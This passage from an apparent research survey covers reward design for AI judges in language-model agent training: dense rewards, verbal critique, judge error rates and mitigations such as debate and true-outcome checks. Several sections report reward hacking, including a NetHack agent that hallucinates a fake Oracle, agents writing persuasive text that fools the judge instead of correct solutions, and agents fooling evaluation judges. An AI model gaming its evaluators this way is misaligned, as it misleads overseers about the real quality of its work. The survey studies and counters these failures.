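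One example compares two attempts to speed up a database query. Both produced faster queries, but only one included a proper check that the results stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times with each method.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt scored higher | Tie | Wrong attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
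| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The weighted scores remove the ties but rank some of the previously tied pairs wrongly. If each tie counts as half right, the three methods score 56, 69 and 77, a smaller improvement than the first column suggests. On a larger set of computing tasks, weighted scores from a single query ranked pairs correctly 74.7% of the time, and averaging 16 queries raised this to 77.5%.

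The number of levels in the judge's scale matters. *RRC* found that a judge's probabilities for a yes-or-no answer often add little. A 20-level scale leaves more room for scores to reflect small differences.

Kwok and colleagues used these scores to train agents on two tasks. The first was a simulated robot task from a collection called LIBERO. They started with a pretrained robot policy and improved it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns repeatedly from stored episodes. After each episode, the judge looked at a sample of video frames and scored the robot's progress up to each one. The reward at step $t$ was

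$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda \rho_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the task's own reward, $\rho_t$ is the progress score and $\lambda$ is its weight, unrelated to the λ in PPO. Agents with the extra reward reached the same success rates about 1.8 times as fast, measured in steps, and finished at 76% instead of 69%. These are averages over five runs on a single task.

The second task was to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge compared the reasoning in each group of responses and scored each response, and Kwok and colleagues added this score to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. Over three runs, the agent needed about 10% fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

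The smaller gain makes sense if Qwen3-8B could already solve many of the problems, because few groups would then consist entirely of failures. The score also arrives only once per response, so it doesn't identify which step of the reasoning went wrong. Neither speed-up includes the judge's computing time. If every update requires a round of comparisons, the judging could easily take more time than a 10% reduction in updates saves.

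There are also two reasons to be cautious about the progress scores. The robot's reward was the score itself, not the change in score, so in principle it could earn reward by staying close to success. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The scores may also partly reflect how long an attempt has lasted, in which case an agent would earn reward just for continuing. On computing tasks, the correlation between step order and score was 0.85 for successful attempts and still 0.77 for failed ones.

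### Exploring with dense rewards, training on the outcome

A dense reward can lead an agent to useful behaviour even if it is a poor final target. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use dense rewards for exploration and the task's outcome for training. Their method, reward-swap policy optimization, repeats this cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains for three updates on dense rewards.
2. The copy plays a batch of episodes. The system stores them, but replaces the dense rewards with the outcome of each episode.
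3. The original agent trains for three updates on outcomes alone. Seven-eighths of the data comes from its own episodes and one-eighth from the most successful stored ones.

If the dense reward is wrong, the copy may play badly, but its failed episodes get no reward in the third step. The original agent therefore learns mainly from the copy's successful episodes.

The dense rewards came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained to score each step between −1 and 1, so that the scores in an episode added up to its outcome. The model learned from outcomes rather than a judge's opinions, but the method would work the same way with a judge's scores.

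The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also estimates advantages for individual steps.

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with RSPO | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |

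For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the gains were 1.8 to 2.9 points in ALFWorld and 2.0 to 6.5 in WebShop. Liu and colleagues think the larger model needs less help because it already tries a wider variety of approaches. Each figure is an average of three runs that often differed by several points, so some individual gains could be due to chance, although RSPO did better in all 12 comparisons.

The method requires more training than the ones it improves on, because it also trains the copy, which the count of 150 updates leaves out. A control experiment in WebShop helps to separate the effect of this extra training from that of dense rewards. The final agent reached 70.6% when the copy trained on dense rewards, but only 64.1%, about the same as with GRPO alone, when the copy trained on outcomes. The dense rewards apparently led the copy to successful episodes that the agent would not have found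 by itself.

Choosing the stored episodes carefully was essential. When Liu and colleagues drew them at random, most were failures, training became unstable, and the success rate fell to 12.8%. An agent trained only on the dense rewards improved at first and then got worse, even though its dense reward kept rising.

### Dividing a conversation's score

In a conversation, no rule can identify the remark that led to success, so a judge has to divide the credit. In *Sotopia-RL*, GPT-4o rated each utterance's contribution, $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues multiplied this rating by the character's goal score for the whole conversation, $G$:

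$$r_t = \alpha_t \, G$$

They compared this with other ways of using the same score. The table's example is a conversation worth 9 points with three utterances, which the judge rated very helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) and useless (0). The last column gives the trained agent's goal score, out of 10, in the hardest scenarios.

| Method | Rewards in the example | Agent's goal score |
|---|---|---|
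| Every utterance gets the full score | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| One selected utterance gets the full score | 9, 0, 0 | 6.64 |
| The utterances share the score | 6, 3, 0 | 6.74 |
| The judge rates each utterance separately | 9, 4.5, 0 | 7.21 |

Only rating each utterance separately improved on the 6.76 scored by the agent trained only to imitate GPT-4o. Sharing a fixed total among utterances may work less well because the reward depends on the length of the conversation. An average utterance gets 3 points if three utterances share a score of 9, but 0.45 if 20 do. The reward model that guides training has no access to the conversation's final length.

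More detailed ratings did not automatically help. When Yu and colleagues replaced a 3-point scale for contributions with a 10-point scale, the agent's goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44. Rewarding the agent for the relationship between the characters and the search for information, as well as the goal, raised the score from 7.21 to 7.81. Even an agent rewarded only for its effect on the relationship reached 7.24, probably because getting on with someone makes it easier to get what one wants.

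This last improvement was much smaller in human ratings. Human raters gave the agent with the combined reward 5.89 and the agent with the goal reward alone 5.80. They gave 5.41 to an older method based on imitation and self-training, which GPT-4o had scored at 6.84. The human ratings suggest that dividing the score helps, but they provide little evidence that the additional dimensions do. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the scores in the table, so the agent may have learned to produce what GPT-4o in particular scores highly.

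### Feedback in words

Written criticism can show an agent what is wrong with an answer, whereas a number can show only that the answer is poor. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such criticism to training. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, answers a question, receives criticism from a 235-billion-parameter judge, and tries again. The agent receives no criticism after training, so it has to learn to get the first answer right.

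Rewarding both attempts was usually not enough. The agent became better at using criticism, but on most tasks its first answers were no better than with ordinary training. Song and colleagues therefore tried two additions:

- **Self-distillation:** the agent learns to produce its revised answer from the original question alone.
- **Feedback modelling:** the agent also learns to predict the judge's criticism of its answers.

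Unlike GRPO, self-distillation calculates the advantage of a revised answer as its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose one of eight first answers is correct and the criticism leads to eight correct revisions. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so the agent learns from all eight. If the method compared the revisions with one another, every advantage would be 0 because their rewards are equal.

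The table gives the share of correct first answers. In Knights and Knaves, the agent must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
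| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The agent improved much more on the puzzles, where the training and test questions were of the same kind, than on MATH500, for which it had trained on a different collection of problems.

To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well on both tasks they tested. But some of the benefit may come from the size of the critic, which has almost 30 times as many parameters as the agent. A critic that can work out the puzzle can include part of the solution in its feedback, so the agent learns from a better model as well as from its own mistakes. Testing a critic of the agent's own size would help separate the two effects, but the experiments do not include one.

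In these tasks, the agent gives a single answer. In a long game, one criticism at the end would have to cover many turns, and the agent would need to replay the game to use it. Written feedback also takes more work than a label, because the judge has to write more and the agent has to make a second attempt.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its analysis of the responses before scoring them, yet give the agent only a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) calls such a judge a thinking reward model. It can judge responses singly or in pairs, or read a whole group as a list and score each one.

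Scoring eight responses one at a time takes eight queries, comparing every pair takes 28, and scoring them all as a list takes one. A list gives the judge the most material for comparison, but all the responses have to fit in one prompt, which is practical for answers to questions and much harder for complete games. When a correct answer is available, the researcher can include it in the prompt.

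Aggarwal and colleagues also train the judge by reinforcement learning, using responses from the agent it will later score and labels from a stronger model. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent learned more from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained this way than from a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker, especially on problems whose answers are hard to check. The trained judge also produced better agents than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model given only instructions. They found that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the agent.

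Another of their experiments shows how much a judge's quality can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers, such as matrices and equations, can be written correctly in many forms. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The result is averaged over several mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Checker used for the reward | Agreement with people | Agent's average score |
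|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.31 |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 16.30 |
| Small model trained to check answers | 83% | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.80 |

The small checker made the agent worse than it was before training, although it agreed with people five times out of six. The agreement figures come from 168 difficult cases on which the rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, so they understate how well the rule-based program does on ordinary answers. This helps explain why it trained a better agent than the small checker did. On another set of problems, where most answers were plain numbers, all three checkers produced similar agents, with average scores between 28.67 and 30.45.

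### The experiments compared

The next table lists the main results. The studies measured different things, so the sizes of the effects are comparable only within a row.

| Study and task | Source of the reward | Density | Algorithm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, TextWorld | Game engine | One reward per 10.22, 2.89 or 1.17 steps | PPO | 41%, 29% and 58% success |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, TextWorld | Game engine | One reward per 10.22, 2.89 or 1.17 steps | RLOO | 35%, 55% and 55% success |
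| Wang and Ammanabrolu, software | Real tests | Once per attempt, binary or graded | GRPO | 4.2% with the binary reward, 22% with the graded one |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, software | Tests written by GPT-4.1 | Once per attempt | GRPO | 9.3%, compared with 4% before training |
| Chen and colleagues, household tasks | Simulator rules | Success only, or with rewards during the task | PPO | Success rises from 46% to 60% |
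| Kwok and colleagues, robot task | Task reward and a judge's progress score | Every step | SAC | About 1.8 times as fast |
| Kwok and colleagues, mathematics | Correct answer, format and a judge's score | Once per response, graded | GRPO | About 1.1 times as fast |
| Liu and colleagues, ALFWorld | Reward model for exploration, task outcome for training | Every step for exploration, once per episode for training | PPO | Success rises from 68.0% to 76.6% |
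| Yu and colleagues, social conversations | GPT-4o | Every utterance | GRPO | Goal score of 7.21 with separate ratings, 5.61 with the same score for all |
| Song and colleagues, Knights and Knaves | Correct answer, with written criticism from a judge | Once per attempt | Self-distillation | 80.2% correct, compared with 37.3% for GRPO |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, mathematics and science | GPT-OSS-120B with a reference answer | Once per response | Policy gradient with clipped updates | Average score rises from 13.31 to 31.80 |

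## Wrong judgements and exploited rewards

Every judge sometimes approves a failure (a false positive) or rejects a success (a false negative). Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Mistakes that the agent can learn to cause are more dangerous, because training makes them more common.

### Random errors

Suppose a policy succeeds in a proportion $p$ of its episodes. The judge approves a failure with probability $a$ and rejects a success with probability $b$. A positive verdict comes either from a success that the judge recognises or from a failure that it approves by mistake, so the expected verdict is

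$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If the judge accepts $a$ = 5% of failures and rejects $b$ = 10% of successes, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.39, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has 0.56. The better policy still gets the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.17. The ranking of policies stays correct as long as $a + b$ is below 1 and the error rates are the same for every policy. If $a + b$ equals 1, the verdicts carry no information about success, and above 1 the worse policy gets the higher reward.

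The same judge is much less useful when success is rare. A random player of the locked-chest game wins one episode in 625, so 62,500 episodes contain about 100 wins. The judge approves 90 of them, but also 5% of the 62,400 failures, which is 3,120 episodes. Only about 3% of its 3,210 approvals are correct.

False positives also make improvement harder to detect. The number of episodes needed to detect a small rise in the success rate is proportional to the variance of the verdicts divided by $(1-a-b)^2$. The table compares this judge with one that makes no errors.

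| True success rate | Positive verdicts that are correct | Episodes needed, relative to an error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 625 | 3% | 42 times as many |
| 1% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 5% | 49% | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 95% | 1.4 times |

Statisticians call $1-a-b$ Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how GRPO learns from noisy verdicts. In the model, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by Youden's index divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. The agent improves if the index is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. While the index is positive, random errors affect how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the verdicts, and it got worse when the index was negative.

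When training is limited, slower learning still produces a worse agent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of wrong rewards in language model training, reports that the Python agents scored 20.8 when the rewards had no errors. With an index of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards had no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although rewards with an index of 0.4 should only slow learning.

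A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}$$

In the example, a "yes" becomes 1.12 and a "no" becomes −0.06, and the average corrected reward equals the true success rate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied this correction to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A 7-billion-parameter judge looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had finished the task. They estimated the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes. The table gives success rates for agents each trained on one operating system.

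| Reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

It is not obvious why the correction helped so much, because within each training run it only shifts and stretches the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The gains may come from larger updates or from chance, since each setting has only one result. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so researchers have to apply it afterwards. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new situations.

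### Errors that the agent can cause

Real judges do not err at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that their mistakes depend on the order of the options and the wording of the prompt, among other things. If mistakes also depend on something the agent controls, training can change the error rates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

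$$r_{\text{judge}} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Noise averages out over many episodes, but the agent can raise $B$. In that study, agents learned to exploit six of eight biases that the researchers had built into a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, this took between 68 and 478 training steps.

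In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added different errors to a perfect checker and used it to train two small language models to add and subtract decimals. Without the added errors, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true success |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, usually with a similar final level |
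| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects every answer in English | A longer delay, until the agent learns to get round the rule |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | Stops too early with one word, collapses with another |

When the checker accepted rough answers, almost every wrong answer was earning a reward by about step 50. All the attempts in a group then had the same reward, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from.

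The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. One usually appeared alongside sound arithmetic, and agents that learned to use it reached 64% success. The other came with a way of working that produced wrong answers, and success fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had with a perfect checker. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so their true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears only in the two wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong attempt, the value is 0.

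A common trigger with a negative value tends to cause collapse, while one with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative value usually disappears, because answers with it seldom earn the true reward. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its safety. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse because the reward pushed the agent towards consistent over- or underestimates.

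### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

In NetHack's Oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for getting next to the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. With this reward and Motif's reward combined, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents that succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when they watched the games, they found that the agent almost never went below the first level. It did the following instead:

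1. It survived, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. It then began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other creatures.
3. It found another monster and stood next to it without attacking.
4. It waited until the monster looked like the Oracle.

The task's test checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent on the screen, so it counted this as success.

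Pressing Enter changes a monster's hallucinated appearance without using a turn, which may explain how the last step could work in 30% of games. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so if each is equally likely to appear, a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle requires about 137 changes of appearance. A weak character would rarely survive that many turns beside a monster, but the agent could stand there and press Enter repeatedly without giving the monster a chance to attack.

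The flaw was in the task's own test, not in the judge's preferences. Llama 2 had only compared game messages and never suggested the trick, which the agent found through trial and error.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. An agent trained only on the task's reward didn't survive and fight well enough to learn that hallucinating could earn that reward. An agent trained only on Motif's reward had those skills but got no reward for seeing the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produce unwanted behaviour when an agent trains on their sum.

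The name may make the task's reward sound better than it was. The reward's test was faulty from the start, and it looked harmless only because agents trained on it were too weak to exploit the fault. Any other method that made the agent equally capable might have exposed it. Evaluating each reward separately would not have revealed the fault, because the agent used to evaluate one would have lacked the skills that the other provides.

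Rewording the judge's prompt, while keeping nearly the same meaning, also changed what the agent learned. It now went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, because the new wording had altered some of the judge's preferences and therefore the reward model. The same rewording made no significant difference when the agent's task was to raise its game score, so a prompt that seems reliable on one task may not be on another.

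Klissarov and colleagues also tried a corrected task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained with Motif still did well, though with a lower success rate. The correction was simple once the researchers knew about the trick, but they could not have discovered the trick from the success rate alone.

### Rising scores without rising success

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can train an agent on a judge's opinion and measure true success separately. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash-Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems. The agent started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. The researchers asked the judge eight times whether each solution's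 final answer was correct and used the share of positive votes as the reward.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less closely related to the correct answers. The agent had learned to write persuasive text instead of better solutions. An agent trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%.

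Rewards for individual steps can fail in the same way. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that learned from a reward model trained on 10,000 episodes. After the first 400 training steps, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its reward continued to increase. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), agents trained only on scores for their reasoning steps reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. About 43% of the increase in reward came from style and vanished when the researchers rephrased the answers.

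Weak judges seem especially easy to exploit. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged school mathematics. The judge's score rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. Penalising large gradients, which indicate that small policy changes strongly affect the reward, reduced the problem and allowed a weaker judge to match a stronger one used without the penalty. In *RLSR* (2025), agents quickly learned to fool small judges, while GPT-4o was much more resistant.

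Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which larger judges were not always better at rejecting meaningless responses given in place of answers. Llama-3-70B approved 81% of these responses on average, and GPT-4o approved 15%. A stronger judge's scores can also be a poor measure of true success. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges that reason before scoring trained agents, and the agents learned to fool the separate, more trusted judge that the researchers used to evaluate them.

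### Is sparse or dense feedback easier to exploit?

Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they give the agent fewer opportunities. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome rewards as more robust than step rewards, but attributes this to their reliance on a true check of the result. A judge's verdict at the end of an episode is not such a check. Kenton and colleagues' agent received only one reward per answer and still learned to exploit it.

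A judge that sees the whole trajectory can notice that early progress led nowhere, but it can still give full reward to a failure that looks like success. The risk is greater when the judge sees only part of the trajectory, as in Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment, where it had to decide from a single screenshot whether the agent had succeeded.

When an agent can be rewarded for apparent progress many times in one episode, even random errors by the judge can encourage delay. Suppose a judge labels every command in a locked-chest game with no turn limit, wrongly rewarding 5% of useless commands ($a$) and failing to reward 10% of useful ones ($b$). Opening the chest earns 0.9 on average and ends the game. Typing *look* beside the unlocked chest earns an average of 0.05 per turn, so 18 wasted turns earn as much as opening it. Although the error rates are the same for every command, the agent can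 collect more mistaken rewards by taking more turns.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that dense rewards could be worse than none. The rewards measured how closely an agent's behaviour matched written instructions, using older models that compare text with images or video. These models gave high scores to unfinished tasks and to steps carried out in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where the player must fetch a key, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. In a grid world with long instructions, agents scored 19.4 with one version of the similarity reward, 24.9 without it and 55.5 with only a novelty bonus.

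Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by starting with correct rewards for each subgoal, then removing some in one version and adding small, undeserved rewards in the other. Adding undeserved rewards did more harm than removing correct ones. They then gave a similarity reward only once per instruction, and only when the match was very close, which raised the grid-world score from 19.4 to 29.7. Also reducing rewards that came too often and adding the novelty bonus raised the score to 56.2, barely above that of the bonus alone. The same combination helped considerably in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Crafter it scored 13.1, against 19.7 for the novelty bonus alone.

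Dense feedback can also prevent some exploits. The Oracle agent ate the mold because doing so led to a reward much later. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains the agent only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step, based on how useful the step seems for the rest of the task. Eating a hallucinogen would then be rewarded only if the overseer approved of it. This method replaces multi-step exploits with single-step ones, which are easier to address, but the agent may miss good plans whose first steps the overseer does not understand.

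A true check of the outcome seems to matter more than how often the agent is rewarded. When only a judge is available, dense scores look riskier, because small scoring errors can add up and the agent can collect points without finishing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a compromise that uses step scores only when every attempt in a group has failed. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when step scores were the main reward.

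### Checking against true outcomes

Occasional accurate checks can repair some training failures but not others. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. When the faulty checker had caused a plateau, using the perfect one every tenth step was enough to bring performance close to normal, with some delay. When it had caused a collapse, they needed the perfect checker every second step. Even then, the agent usually kept the behaviour that triggered the false rewards and learned to combine it with correct answers.

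The choice of cases to check also matters. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, agents learned from their own majority answers, and the researchers obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. These labels prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully but not when they chose them at random. RSPO, Liu and colleagues' method that explores with dense rewards, goes further and trains the final agent only on true outcomes.

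Checks on a small sample can give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the researchers adjusted on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was only 51.9%. Checks should therefore use new cases, preferably from the agent's latest behaviour. For goals such as politeness, the only true outcome to check may be the opinion of the people the agent is meant to please.

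### Refreshing the reward model

A fixed reward model can become less accurate as training changes the agent's behaviour. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this happened to a model that scored reasoning steps. WebRL, a method for training web agents, therefore updates its reward model on the current agent's episodes. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), this reduces the mismatch that agents can exploit.

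New labels do not help if the judge producing them makes the same mistakes, so the judge itself may need training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a judge on inputs that had previously fooled it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses they had seen before disappeared. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

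Blocking exploits one at a time can also lead agents to find new ones. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes agents that exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge in several ways. When the researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, the agents found others. The same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use during training.

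### Several judges, or an opponent

Requiring approval from all three of a set of independent judges would greatly reduce false positives. With $a$ = 5% and $b$ = 10% for each judge, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the false-negative rate is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In the 62,500 random episodes of the locked-chest game, the judges would approve about 73 wins and 8 failures, so 90% of the positive verdicts would be correct, compared with 3% for a single judge. If all three judges made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 3%.

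Real judges are much closer to the second case than you would expect from their number. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that using a group of judges also preserves the doubts they share. If they all hesitate to accept a correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse to give it. Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less effective. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, taking eight votes from the judge did not stop the agent from exploiting it.

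*ZeroGUI* (2025) uses repeated votes to judge agents that operate a computer. It approves an episode only if the votes are unanimous, because false positives did more harm than false negatives in its experiments. The judge doesn't see the agent's own statements, which may falsely claim success. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared this method's judgements with those of human experts on 500 tasks and found that they agreed 76.6% of the time, so requiring unanimous votes still left many errors.

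A critic can give a judge information that more votes cannot. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so it was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary judge and training with the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters because a researcher without true answers would not know when to stop training.

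When the debate had no length limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Training with debate also took more steps, and the tests covered only mathematics, where an objection is easier to check than in a dispute about style or values. Without a critic, the agent exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time.

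### Abstaining when unsure

A judge can also abstain. Klissarov and colleagues let Motif's judge return no preference between two messages, partly to reduce the effect of its mistakes. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest abstaining when the judge's confidence is low, especially if $1-a-b$ is small, because their correction then magnifies the noise.

The researcher still has to decide what reward the agent gets when the judge abstains. If the reward is 0, every doubtful success becomes a false negative. If it is 0.5, an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time gains by making its episodes hard to judge. Dropping these episodes from training, as Kwon and colleagues did with unclear answers, avoids both problems, but the agent then learns nothing from the dropped episodes. This can waste many episodes, because language models tuned to abstain tend to do so too often, as *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge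 Stays Home* notes. If a judge mostly abstains on difficult episodes, the agent gets less feedback on the episodes it could learn most from.
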